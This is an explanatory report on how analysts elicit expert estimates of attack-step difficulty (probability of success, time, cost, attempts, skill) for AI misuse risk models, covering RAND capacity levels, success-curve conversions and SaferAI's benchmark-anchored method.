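# Choosing what quantity experts estimate about the steps of an attack

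## What experts are asked about attack steps, and about which attackers

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers try to estimate how much an AI system would help someone carry out a serious attack, for instance on computer networks or with a biological weapon. They often write down a pathway, the ordered or branching set of steps that leads from intent to harm, and judge each step separately. A step is one task that the attacker must complete. Computer security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain. Companies often start from the security field's existing kill chains, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

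### Why analysts split attacks and turn to experts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that experts answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones, which require them to weigh many factors at once. A narrow step is also easier to match with a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do), since most benchmarks cover narrow skills.

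Splitting an attack into smaller steps has drawbacks, however. An expert who judges a whole stage of an attack can draw on knowledge of how such stages have turned out, including by routes that nobody wrote down, and a finer list of steps will miss some of those routes. Two experts may also picture different methods for the same small step, and their combined estimates may then not describe any coherent attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once they think an expert could estimate the step, and they leave out steps that an attacker could skip.

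Some steps of an attack are much harder than others. A bottleneck is a step that stops most attackers or takes a large share of the effort. Murray and colleagues cite earlier work on cyberattacks that counts any step needing at least 10% of the attack's total resources as a bottleneck. A step that needs few resources can still be a bottleneck if it stops nearly everyone who lacks a rare skill.

Worms are malicious programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), the hard step in making a very damaging worm is developing an "elite exploit", a powerful tool for breaking into widely used software. The paper gives the example of the Shadow Brokers, a group that in April 2017 published such exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, other attackers had used them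 in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively. The cybersecurity experts and forecasters whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed broadly agreed that developing an elite exploit is much harder than the other steps, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. A wrong number for such a hard step can make the estimate for the whole pathway badly wrong, while a similar error on an easy step has little effect.

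Nobody has good data for most attack steps. Researchers cannot run controlled experiments on real adversaries (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). Analysts therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting specialists' numerical estimates and how uncertain they are about them. Other industries have used it for decades. For a 1990 study of the risks at five US nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over multiple years. Even a modest three-round study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

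Elicitation is expensive, which is one reason not to treat it as a shortcut. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) argues that it should build on the best available research, and that decision-makers should use it only when that research still leaves them knowing too little to act in time. Attack steps often, but not always, meet this condition. For some steps, researchers can run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without help from AI.

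### What an expert's answer looks like

Murray and colleagues collect their estimates with the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate), which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert studies the question and answers it in private. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers under code names and leads a discussion to share evidence and clear up differences in how people read the question. The experts don't have to reach agreement. They answer again in private, and an analyst combines the second set of answers mathematically, usually by averaging them.

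An answer in the standard format consists of four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. The order matters because experts who start with the extremes have to think about how things could turn out unusually well or badly before they settle on a best guess.

A harmless example of a step is an amateur astronomer grinding the main mirror for a home-made telescope. An expert might say that this takes between 12 and 40 weeks, with a best guess of 20, and that she is 60% confident in the range. Another expert may have given a range with 90% confidence, so the analyst rescales every range to a common confidence level, typically 80% or 90%. To go from 60% to 80%, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which moves the low value from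 12 to about 9 weeks and the high value from 40 to about 47. The expert sees the new range and can change it if it does not match what she believes.

The discussion can greatly change the group's estimate. In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave an answer of 0.50 or less, but the remaining answer raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

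Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth number when experts estimate the probability of a single event. A probability already expresses how sure the expert is, and they found it awkward to ask how sure the expert is of that probability. Murray and colleagues still collect all four numbers for every quantity, including probabilities. Asking for a count, such as how many out of 100 similar people would succeed, can ease the difficulty. Hemming and colleagues recommend this kind of wording wherever possible because experts are less likely to misread it.

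### Five quantities an expert could estimate

The format does not specify what the number should measure. The table lists five candidates, each with a question about the telescope mirror. The people in these questions are amateurs who have never ground a mirror, except in the last row. The mirror counts as finished when it passes a stated optical test.

| Quantity | What the expert estimates | Example question |
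|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | The chance that a stated actor completes the step within a stated budget, given that all earlier steps succeeded | Out of 100 amateurs with $1,000 and six months each, how many will finish a mirror? |
| Time | How long the actor works on the step before completing it | After how many weeks will 50 of the 100 have finished? |
| Cost | How much money the actor needs to complete the step | How much money must each amateur have for 50 of the 100 to finish within six months? |
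| Failed attempts | How many complete tries end in failure before one succeeds | How many mirrors will an amateur spoil, on average, before finishing one? |
| Skill | The lowest level of training or experience at which the actor can complete the step within the budget | How many mirrors must people have made before (none, one, five or twenty) for half of them to finish this one in six months with $1,000? |

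A budget here means the time, money and staff an attacker has for a step or a whole pathway. Uplift is the change in any of the five quantities when the attacker has a given AI system. With the system, an attacker may be more likely to succeed or may spend less money, or a student may manage something that used to require a specialist.

### RAND's operational capacity levels

All five numbers depend on who is attacking, so analysts sort attackers into actor tiers, classes that differ in people, skill, time and money. One common set is the five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on protecting the learned parameters of AI models from theft, introduced these levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in full.

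| Level and title | People | Time | Total budget | Existing infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access to the target organisation |
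| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals in information security | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
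| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access from decades of work |

The levels are unevenly spaced, with budgets growing tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. People, skill, time and money also rise together, so a brilliant specialist with $500 has no obvious place on the scale. RAND acknowledges that it has combined several factors into one and advises readers to pick the level that fits best.

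For question writers, it matters more that the levels describe operations rather than attackers. The budget in each row is for one operation, and the titles only illustrate who might carry it out. By the definitions, the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations that are the most capable states' top priorities. The same intelligence agency may therefore work at either level, and a capable hacker group can run OC2 operations against targets it cares little about.

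Analysts still often use the levels to describe attackers. Murray and colleagues, for example, recommend them for classifying threat actors. This does little harm if the question states the level's people, time and money. If it mentions only "an OC4 actor", one expert may picture a single operation with $10 million and another the agency's whole arsenal, and their answers will differ for reasons unrelated to the step. The gap can be wide because states reuse tools and infrastructure. As RAND notes, another attack then costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing.

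### What a clear question has to contain

Decision analysts, who apply probability to practical choices, use the clairvoyant test to check whether a question is clear. A question passes if someone who knew every fact, past and future, but exercised no judgment could answer it without asking what the questioner meant. "How hard is it for a beginner to make a telescope mirror?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know who counts as a beginner, how much time and money the beginner has, how large the mirror is, and when it counts as finished. A question about an attack step likewise needs to specify the actor, the actor's time and money, the target, and what counts as completion.

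RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible various methods of theft were at each level. It told them to judge the chance that a single operation would succeed, since at least one success is more likely across many operations. They were to assume that the target was an average technology company with only commonplace security. A method counted as successful if it directly brought the attacker closer to the model's parameters, even if other methods were needed to complete the theft. Gaining access to a random company device with no useful permissions did not count.

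RAND's scores also cover whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and the risk. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance as well as inability, so analysts should not treat it as the chance that a determined attacker completes the step.

The principle also applies outside security. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a document on the European Food Safety Authority's guidance, requires elicitors to specify conditions of place and time, define the units, and ask for something "in principle observable". Halstead and Righetti come close to this standard in their survey. They asked respondents to suppose that a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers could produce an elite exploit in three months of full-time work with help from the best AI models. This scenario specifies the actor, the time, the result and the share who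 succeed, but leaves out money.

By the same test, the OC levels need some work before they can go into a question. OC2's "up to $10,000" is precise, but "several weeks" could mean three or ten, and people will disagree about who is "broadly capable". An elicitor who uses OC2 has to choose a number of weeks and describe the person's abilities.

Of the five quantities, the clairvoyant could report how many weeks went by, how much money someone spent and how many tries failed. Asked about the probability that a particular group succeeds, the clairvoyant could say only whether it did, because the probability expresses the expert's uncertainty. The event must still be clearly defined, even though the number is a matter of judgment. A question about "advanced" skill has no answer until somebody ties the word to something observable, such as years of training or a list of completed tasks.

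### Where the positions divide

Even with clear wording, there is disagreement about which of the five quantities to ask for, and part of it is about accuracy. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, measure accuracy as the distance between an expert's best guess and the truth. They distinguish it from calibration, the share of an expert's ranges that contain the truth. An expert may be accurate but poorly calibrated, or the reverse, and may do better when estimating weeks than when estimating percentages.

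An estimate also needs converting before it can be compared with RAND's tiers or a safety threshold if it uses different units. RAND's tiers consist of people, skill, time and money. A safety threshold is the stated level of capability or risk at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards, and it often refers to attackers with little skill.

The remaining questions are whether estimates for single steps can be combined into one estimate for the whole attack, and what an analyst must assume about the attacker to combine them.

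## How probability, time, cost, attempts and skill are related for a single step

Suppose 100 similar attackers start work on the same step. Some finish early, some finish late, and some may never finish. A success curve plots the share who have finished against the time or money each has spent. Probability of success, time, cost and failed attempts can all be read from this curve, and attackers with a different level of skill have a different curve. An analyst needs the whole curve to convert one of these quantities into another. If only one number is available, the analyst must assume the rest of the curve's shape, and an assumption chosen for convenience can nearly double the estimated chance of success.

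### Reading the success curve

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, adapted a measure from reliability engineering, the probability that a device has failed by a given time. They thought time alone suited attacks poorly, since a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed using the attacker's effort instead, which includes money, elapsed time, experience and ability. If E is the effort that a breach requires, then F(e) = P(E ≤ e) is the probability that an attacker who expends effort e has succeeded.

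Other analysts kept time on the horizontal axis. In *Time-Dependent Analysis of Attacks*, Arnold, Hermanns and colleagues calculate the probability that an attack succeeds within time t. Simulation software still works this way. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a modeller can give each attack step a probability distribution over the time it requires.

To get a probability of success, the analyst picks a budget and reads the height of the curve there. To get a time or a cost, the analyst picks a height, such as 50%, and reads the budget where the curve reaches it. To get failed attempts, the analyst uses the same curve with the number of attempts on the horizontal axis.

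An attacker uses up time, money and attempts on a step, but not skill. It is clearer to draw a separate curve for each level of skill than to include ability in effort, as Littlewood and colleagues do. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) similarly use skill to set the expected number of tries, and count 5.8 days for each.

### The conversion formulas

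In the simplest case, each attempt has the same probability of success p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for a language model that tries one mathematics problem many times.

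The expected number of attempts, m, is 1/p. The actor always makes a first attempt, which fails with probability 1 − p. After a failure, the actor is back at the start and needs m more attempts on average, so m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which simplifies to pm = 1. Only the last attempt succeeds, so the average number of failures is 1/p − 1. If each attempt takes d days and costs c dollars, the step takes d/p days and costs c/p dollars on average.

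When work doesn't divide into attempts, the analyst can divide the time T into very short intervals of length h, each with a chance h/τ of success, where τ is the average time to success. The probability that nothing succeeds is (1 − h/τ)^(T/h), which approaches exp(−T/τ) as the intervals shrink. The probability of success by time T is therefore 1 − exp(−T/τ). In this constant-rate model, someone who has worked for a year without success is as likely to succeed tomorrow as someone who started today.

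Suppose that each attempt takes 10 days, costs $1,000 and succeeds 20% of the time, and that the actor has 90 days and enough money for every attempt that fits in them. Success takes an average of 1/0.2 = 5 attempts, so the actor can expect 4 failures, 50 days of work and $5,000 in costs. Nine attempts fit in the 90 days, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^9, or 87%.

For the same step, the 50 days is an average over actors who carry on until they succeed, including those who need more than 90 days. The 87% is the chance of succeeding within a budget, so it depends on which part of the budget runs out first. An actor with 90 days but only $5,000 can afford five attempts, and the chance falls to 67%.

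The constant-rate formula with τ = 50 days gives 83% instead of 87%. The two models have the same average time to success, but at a constant rate 18% of actors succeed in any ten days of work, compared with 20% in the other model. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in most expert estimates.

For half of all actors to finish within nine attempts, each attempt must succeed at least 7.4% of the time. If training changes only this success rate, the lowest sufficient skill is the least training that brings an actor's rate up to 7.4%.

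### Actors who never succeed

So far every actor has had the same 20% chance of success on each attempt. Suppose instead that half of the actors succeed on 40% of their attempts and the other half never succeed. Across all actors, first attempts still succeed 20% of the time, but after a few attempts most of the first group will have succeeded at least once and none of the second group will have.

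| Attempts | Days | Cost | Finished, if every actor has a 20% chance | Finished, if half have a 40% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20 | $2,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 3 | 30 | $3,000 | 49% | 39% |
| 5 | 50 | $5,000 | 67% | 46% |
| 9 | 90 | $9,000 | 87% | 49% |
| 20 | 200 | $20,000 | 99% | just under 50% |

In the mixed group, capable actors succeed and stop trying, so a growing share of those still trying cannot do the step. The next attempt succeeds 15% of the time among actors who have failed once, and 11% among those who have failed twice. An analyst who applied the formula to the 20% would report 87%, but the true figure is 49%.

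The average time across all actors is infinite because half of them never finish. Those who succeed take 25 days on average. An expert who has mostly seen successful cases might well answer "25 days", which would make this step look easier than the original 50-day step, even though this one stops far more attackers.

The same problem can arise with a single attacker. An expert may think it equally likely that the attacker has a 40% chance of success per attempt and that the step is infeasible for this attacker. Her probability of success is then 20% for the first attempt and 49% for at least one success in nine attempts. Littlewood and colleagues make the general point for reliability that the constant-rate curve holds only for a known rate, and that analysts also have to describe their beliefs about the rate because nobody knows it exactly.

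In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) tracked repeated attempts by grant applicants, start-up founders and terrorist organisations. Their largest dataset covers 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health by 139,091 investigators. In all three fields, the group that failed and never went on to succeed was of a similar order of magnitude to the group that eventually succeeded. The two groups made about as many attempts and performed about equally well on the first, which suggests that a first attempt is a poor guide to eventual success. Some of the unsuccessful group may have stopped trying when they could still have succeeded, because the study counted anyone whose last failure was at least five years earlier as unsuccessful.

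The conversion also fails when everyone has some chance of success but the chances are very unequal. Schaeffer and colleagues studied language models that repeatedly tried 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. For example, if the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of first attempts succeed, but 1/(n + 1) of the problems are still unsolved after n attempts, which is 10% after nine. If every problem had a 50% chance on each attempt, only 0.2% would be unsolved after nine.

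Some models of attacks allow for permanent failure and others don't. Arnold and colleagues assume that an attacker with enough time can compromise any system, so their curves eventually reach 100%. Xiong, Hacks and Lagerström (2021), in *A Method for Assigning Probability Distributions in Attack Simulation Languages*, combine the probability that the attacker can complete a step at all with a distribution of the time it takes. For one step, the attacker succeeds in 35% of cases and never succeeds in the rest. This structure is better suited to bottlenecks, but the 35% is doubtful because it is the share of organisations that this kind of attack had affected, not the share of attackers who try the step and are able to complete it.

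In another example, Xiong and colleagues confuse two readings of the curve. They start from a 71.2% chance of success within one day, but model it as a 71.2% chance of ever succeeding, with an average time of one day for attackers who do. Under that model, only 45% of attackers succeed within the first day.

The distinction matters a good deal for uplift. Suppose an AI system halves the length of each attempt, so that 18 attempts fit into 90 days. If every actor has a 20% chance per attempt, success within the budget rises from 87% to 98%. In the mixed group it rises only from 49% to 50%, because faster attempts don't help people who cannot do the step. If the system instead made 20 of the 50 incapable actors as good as the capable ones, without changing the speed, success in the mixed group would rise to 69%.

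### Learning, detection, fixed costs and waiting

The formulas also assume that attempts are alike, that the actor can always try again, and that each attempt adds the same time and cost.

People usually learn from failure. If the first attempt succeeds 20% of the time and each failure adds five percentage points, the chance of success within nine attempts is 99%, compared with 87% if every attempt had a 20% chance. The analyst gets 99% by multiplying the chances of failure (0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 and so on) and subtracting the result from 1. Even ruling out what did not work is a form of learning. Someone who tries the ten possible settings of a lock at random, without repeating any, needs 5.5 tries on average and never more than ten. The formula for independent attempts gives an average of ten and no upper limit. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar observation about a finite list of passwords.

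Learning does not always bring quick success. Yin and colleagues found that the last failure before a success was better than the first failure, though the evidence was weaker for start-ups. Yet runs of failures were longer than either pure chance or steady learning would produce. They attribute this to some people building on earlier attempts while others keep replacing parts that already worked. Attackers may also run out of ideas, which lowers their chance of success per attempt. That chance can also change for outside reasons. Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags (2015) note that the cost and success probability of attacks typically vary over time, and that some attacks are possible only while an opportunity lasts.

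Detection can end an attack before the budget runs out. If each failed attempt in the original example carries a 10% chance that the defender notices and stops the actor, the chance of success within nine attempts drops from 87% to 68%. Even with unlimited time, it would rise only to 71%. The average time to success is again infinite, this time because the defender stops some actors for good. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) treats the available time as random. The defender returns at unpredictable intervals, and the attacker has to finish before the next return.

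CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) found, in initial explorations of its model, that intruders succeeded only if they were several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender was at detecting them. This result doesn't come from observed intrusions, but it is a good reason for a question to specify whether detection ends the attempt.

Time and money spent before the first attempt shift the start of the curve. Suppose the actor in the original example first has to spend 20 days and $4,000 on equipment. The average cost rises from $5,000 to $9,000 and the average time from 50 to 70 days. Only seven attempts now fit into the 90 days, so the chance of success falls to 79%. An actor with $4,000 in total has no chance of success, whereas without the equipment cost the same money would pay for four attempts, which give a 59% chance. Multiplying the cost of one attempt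 by the number of attempts leaves out the fixed cost and its effect on the chance of success.

Money can replace time only if attempts can run at the same time. Nine equally capable teams that each make one attempt will together have an 87% chance of success in ten days, for the same $9,000 that one team would spend over 90 days. But a newly cast glass blank for a telescope mirror must cool slowly, and spending another $1,000 will not make it cool any faster. By contrast, Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a bribe, where the chance of success depends on the sum offered and hardly at all on time. A curve showing the chance of success against either time or money therefore needs a stated amount of the other.

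### Points on the curve, averages and medians

The average time to finish a step gives little information about the shape of the curve. Consider three steps that each take 50 days on average. The first always takes exactly 50 days. The second follows the constant-rate model. In the third, 90% of actors finish in 10 days and the remaining 10% take 410 days. After 10 days, the shares of actors who have finished are 0%, 18% and 90%. A safety team worried about an attacker with ten days would treat these steps very differently.

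Two points on the curve are much more useful than one. In the table above, the one-attempt figures are identical, but the nine-attempt figures are 87% and 49%. Asking experts a third question, how many of 100 actors would never finish however long they tried, shows where the curve levels off. It also prompts them to think about failures they might otherwise forget.

Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt collected expert estimates of the effort a professional tester needs for a 50% and a 95% chance of finding a flaw in software. By these estimates, two weeks were enough for a 50% chance in every type of project they considered, and one working week was enough for a 95% chance in some types. An analyst can also use the two estimates for the same type of project to check the constant-rate model, which implies that reaching 95% takes 4.3 times as long as reaching 50%.

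Research on AI agents has used this kind of check. Kwa and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), plotted agents' success against the time that a task takes a human. Success falls as tasks get longer, since longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that it was a quarter to a sixth, so the constant-rate model did not fit well.

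Ord has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that we cannot infer this from the curve. If tasks of the same length differ in hidden difficulty, a constant or rising failure rate within each task can produce the same curve as a falling one. For attack steps, an analyst therefore cannot tell from a flattening curve whether individual attackers are running out of ideas or the capable ones have already finished.

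Zhao's remedy is to have each actor repeat the same task. In the example where everyone has a 20% chance, an actor succeeds in both of two fresh attempts 4% of the time. In the mixed group, this happens 8% of the time, because actors who succeed once are more likely to succeed again. The method assumes that the first attempt does not affect the second, which is easier to arrange with an AI agent than with a person who remembers the first attempt.

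A median can be finite when the average is infinite. The median time is when half of the actors have finished, whether the others need another month or never finish. In the 71.2% example from Xiong and colleagues, the average time is infinite but the median is about 1.2 days. With Schaeffer and colleagues' mathematics problems, if the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model would eventually solve every problem and the median number of attempts is one, but the average is still infinite.

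An analyst can get a finite average by counting every unfinished actor as having stopped at the deadline. In the mixed group, this average is 57 days with a 90-day deadline and about 460 days with a 900-day deadline, so it depends mainly on the deadline chosen. The median is the same under either deadline, as long as half of the actors finish before the earlier one.

In the mixed group, the share of actors who have finished approaches 50% without ever reaching it, so the median time is infinite as well. The median will often be infinite for bottlenecks, which may stop most attackers. The elicitor can then ask when a smaller share will have finished, such as 30 of the 100 actors. In the mixed group, that happens after the second attempt, on day 20.

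## The case for asking for a probability of success

SaferAI, an organisation that builds quantitative models of AI risk, mainly asks experts how likely each step of an attack is to succeed. In its methodology paper, Murray and colleagues compare this choice with earlier work on cyberattacks, which defined bottlenecks by their share of an attack's resources and measured how much AI lowers their cost. They think likelihood can also identify bottlenecks and "might be the more universal of the two measures across risk ...".

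### Why SaferAI prefers probabilities

SaferAI wants one method for all the risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. Money is a natural measure for a criminal gang, which pays staff and rents equipment. If people lose control of an AI system, there may be no attacker paying for anything, but an expert can still estimate the chance of each event that leads to harm. This argument is plausible but largely untested. SaferAI has tried its method most extensively on cyberattacks and expects that it may need adapting for other domains.

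Probability also enters the risk equation directly. Murray and colleagues calculate risk as how often a sequence of events starts, multiplied by the probability that it runs to the end and by the resulting harm. An analyst who has an estimate of time or cost must first convert it into a probability, which requires the success curve.

The calculation is simple in the ransomware model from SaferAI's cyber report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The model covers criminal groups of about ten people who extort money from small and medium-sized companies. Without AI, its most likely values are ten such groups and 200 attempts per group each year, and its estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds technically is about 10%. Multiplying these three numbers gives 200 successful attacks a year. The model also assumes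 that about 30% of successful attacks lead to a ransom payment, which would mean 60 payments a year.

Probabilities of success can also help find an attack's bottlenecks. If an attack needs every step, its chance of success is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Raising one step's probability from p to 1, with the others unchanged, multiplies the attack's chance of success by 1/p. Help that makes a step certain to succeed therefore multiplies that chance by only about 1.11 if the step already succeeds 90% of the time, but by 10 if it succeeds 10% of the time.

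Estimates of the probability of success will miss bottlenecks that are slow but reliable. A patient amateur may be almost certain to finish polishing a telescope mirror, although polishing takes up most of the project. Polishing is a bottleneck by the 10%-of-resources rule, but you couldn't tell that from its probability of success. In SaferAI's models, time-consuming steps instead limit how many attacks a group can attempt each year.

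### What SaferAI asks experts

SaferAI built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The attacks range from phishing by an OC1 amateur to espionage by an OC5 state operation. Every model has four kinds of factor: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success, and the harm from a successful attack.

To estimate the probability of success, SaferAI splits the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods. Its 14 "tactics" are broad goals, such as gaining access to a network. Murray and colleagues decided against mapping every route through one typical network because one network could not represent the variety of real targets, data on specific networks are sparse, and experts would have had to supply too many numbers. They leave out any tactic whose failure would not clearly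 stop the attack. The ransomware model includes 11 of the 14 tactics.

Experts see the baseline probability of success for a tactic, which assumes that AI gives attackers negligible help. They then estimate the probability for an actor of the stated tier with unrestricted access to an AI system of a stated ability. SaferAI describes that ability by the hardest benchmark task the system can solve.

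Experts also assume that the attacker has succeeded at the previous tactic. Strictly, each probability in the product should be conditional on success at every earlier tactic. The two conditions are equivalent if each tactic can begin only after the one before it has succeeded, because success at the fifth then implies success at the first four. But attackers can use tactics in different orders, as Murray and colleagues point out. An attacker who has completed five tactics is probably more skilled than one who is only known to have completed the fifth, so their chances of success at the next tactic can differ.

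Keeping the four factors separate helps show what AI changes. SaferAI defines efficacy uplift as the probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attempts (the number of actors times the attempts each makes). A system that makes criminals faster but no more likely to succeed raises only the volume. The number of actors can also depend on things AI does little to change. In SaferAI's workshop, experts said the hardest barrier to joining the ransomware business is not technical. For example, one criminal service had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

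Time still matters in these models because the number of attempts depends on it. For the ransomware groups, SaferAI assumes that half of all attacks fail after one person-day of work, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. The average is 4.25 person-days, which SaferAI rounds up to five. Six people working on attacks could then make six attempts a week. SaferAI halves this to three, or about 150 a year, because such a small group would struggle to manage six. An AI system that shortened the work would increase the number of attempts even if no tactic became more likely to succeed.

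A second estimate starts from historical records, which suggest three or four successful attacks per person per year. Dividing by a 10% chance of success gives about 35 attempts per person, or 350 for a group of ten. SaferAI settled on 200 attempts as the most likely value, with a range from 75 to 500. If the true probability of success were 5%, the second estimate would be 700 attempts. The number of successful attacks would be unchanged, but AI could then raise the probability of success up to twentyfold instead of tenfold.

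The tier also leaves the budget somewhat unclear. SaferAI defines an OC3 actor as one that carries out operations up to the OC3 level, which may take months and cost $1 million. But a typical attack in the ransomware model takes only about five person-days, so experts may assume very different amounts of effort per attempt.

Groups within a tier also differ. Some experts in the workshop thought that AI could raise the average success rate by helping the weaker OC3 groups, even if it did nothing for the stronger ones. Others pointed out that weaker groups may carry out fewer attacks. Suppose nine weak groups each make 100 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time, while one strong group makes 900 attempts and succeeds 30% of the time. The average group succeeds 7.5% of the time, but the average attempt succeeds 17.5% of the time, because the strong group makes half of all attempts. If AI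 doubles the weak groups' success rate, the average over groups rises by 60%, to 12%, but the average over attempts rises by only 14%, to 20%. The risk equation needs the average over attempts, so anyone asking experts about "an OC3 actor" should specify which average they want.

### Benchmark tasks as the scale for AI ability

One of SaferAI's two benchmarks is Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles from competitions. SaferAI ranks the puzzles' difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. An expert might be asked to assume that an AI system can solve every puzzle up to one with a first-solve time of 43 minutes, and then to estimate an attacker's chance of success at a tactic. The 43 minutes describe the AI system's ability, not how long the attacker will need.

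SaferAI first tried the approach in a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The pilot used the IDEA protocol to link one benchmark, Cybench, to one risk factor. In the later ransomware model, experts estimated ten factors, each linked to either Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws.

The approach lets experts estimate the effect of systems that do not exist yet. An uplift study can test only current systems, and nobody could run a realistic study for some attackers. Murray and colleagues give the example of OC5 operations against espionage targets. But the benchmark scale has an upper limit, so two systems that solve every task get the same score even if one is more capable.

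First-solve time is also a rough measure of difficulty. A puzzle may take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult, and the fastest team may not be typical. AI systems don't solve puzzles strictly in order of first-solve time either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, solved about 99% of the puzzles with times below 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones. SaferAI tried several ways to turn such results into one "hardest task" and got nearly the same answer each time. But the result depends on which tasks the experts considered. The human experts gave estimates for only five Cybench puzzles, and the hardest one that SaferAI credited the model with solving had a first-solve time of 11 minutes. The language models that SaferAI used as simulated experts covered ten puzzles, so the same AI model was credited with solving a 43-minute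 one.

BountyBench has no first-solve times, so SaferAI had a language model rank the benchmark's 47 tasks from easiest to hardest in four ways, then combined the rankings. A cybersecurity expert checked part of the result. The best system known to the team in October 2025 had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To place the system on this scale, the team added those ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting with the easiest, whose ranks total no more than 113. The first 14 ranks total 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve all 14 tasks, although it had solved two of them and three much harder ones.

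The experts estimated how much an attacker would gain from a system that reliably solves easy tasks and fails at hard ones, but the real system's abilities were much more uneven. Their estimates may therefore be too low for a step that resembles the task ranked 41 and too high for one that needs several of the easier skills. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions.

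### Difficulties with one probability per tactic

Some preparatory steps cannot fail in the ordinary sense, because a group that finds no target and prepares no tools never launches an attack. SaferAI therefore sometimes sets the probability for these tactics to 100% and accounts for complete failures by lowering the number of attempts. But the quality of preparation varies, and poor preparation makes later steps harder. An expert who thinks AI improves preparation must include that benefit in the probabilities of later tactics, or the model will leave it out.

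SaferAI also treats every tactic as either a success or a failure. Real attackers may gain access to a network but leave traces that make detection more likely later, or copy only some of the data they wanted. The model leaves out these partial results, although they affect the chances that later tactics succeed and how much harm the attack does.

When an attacker uses a tactic several times, experts must give one probability that covers all the uses. Suppose an attack needs the same tactic three times, and the first use succeeds 80% of the time. If each use has the same independent chance of success, all three succeed about 51% of the time. If a method that works once always works again, that probability is 80%. Experts must also guess how many times the attacker will need the tactic. Murray and colleagues accepted this difficulty in exchange for a simpler model, but they warn that it may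 make the estimates worse.

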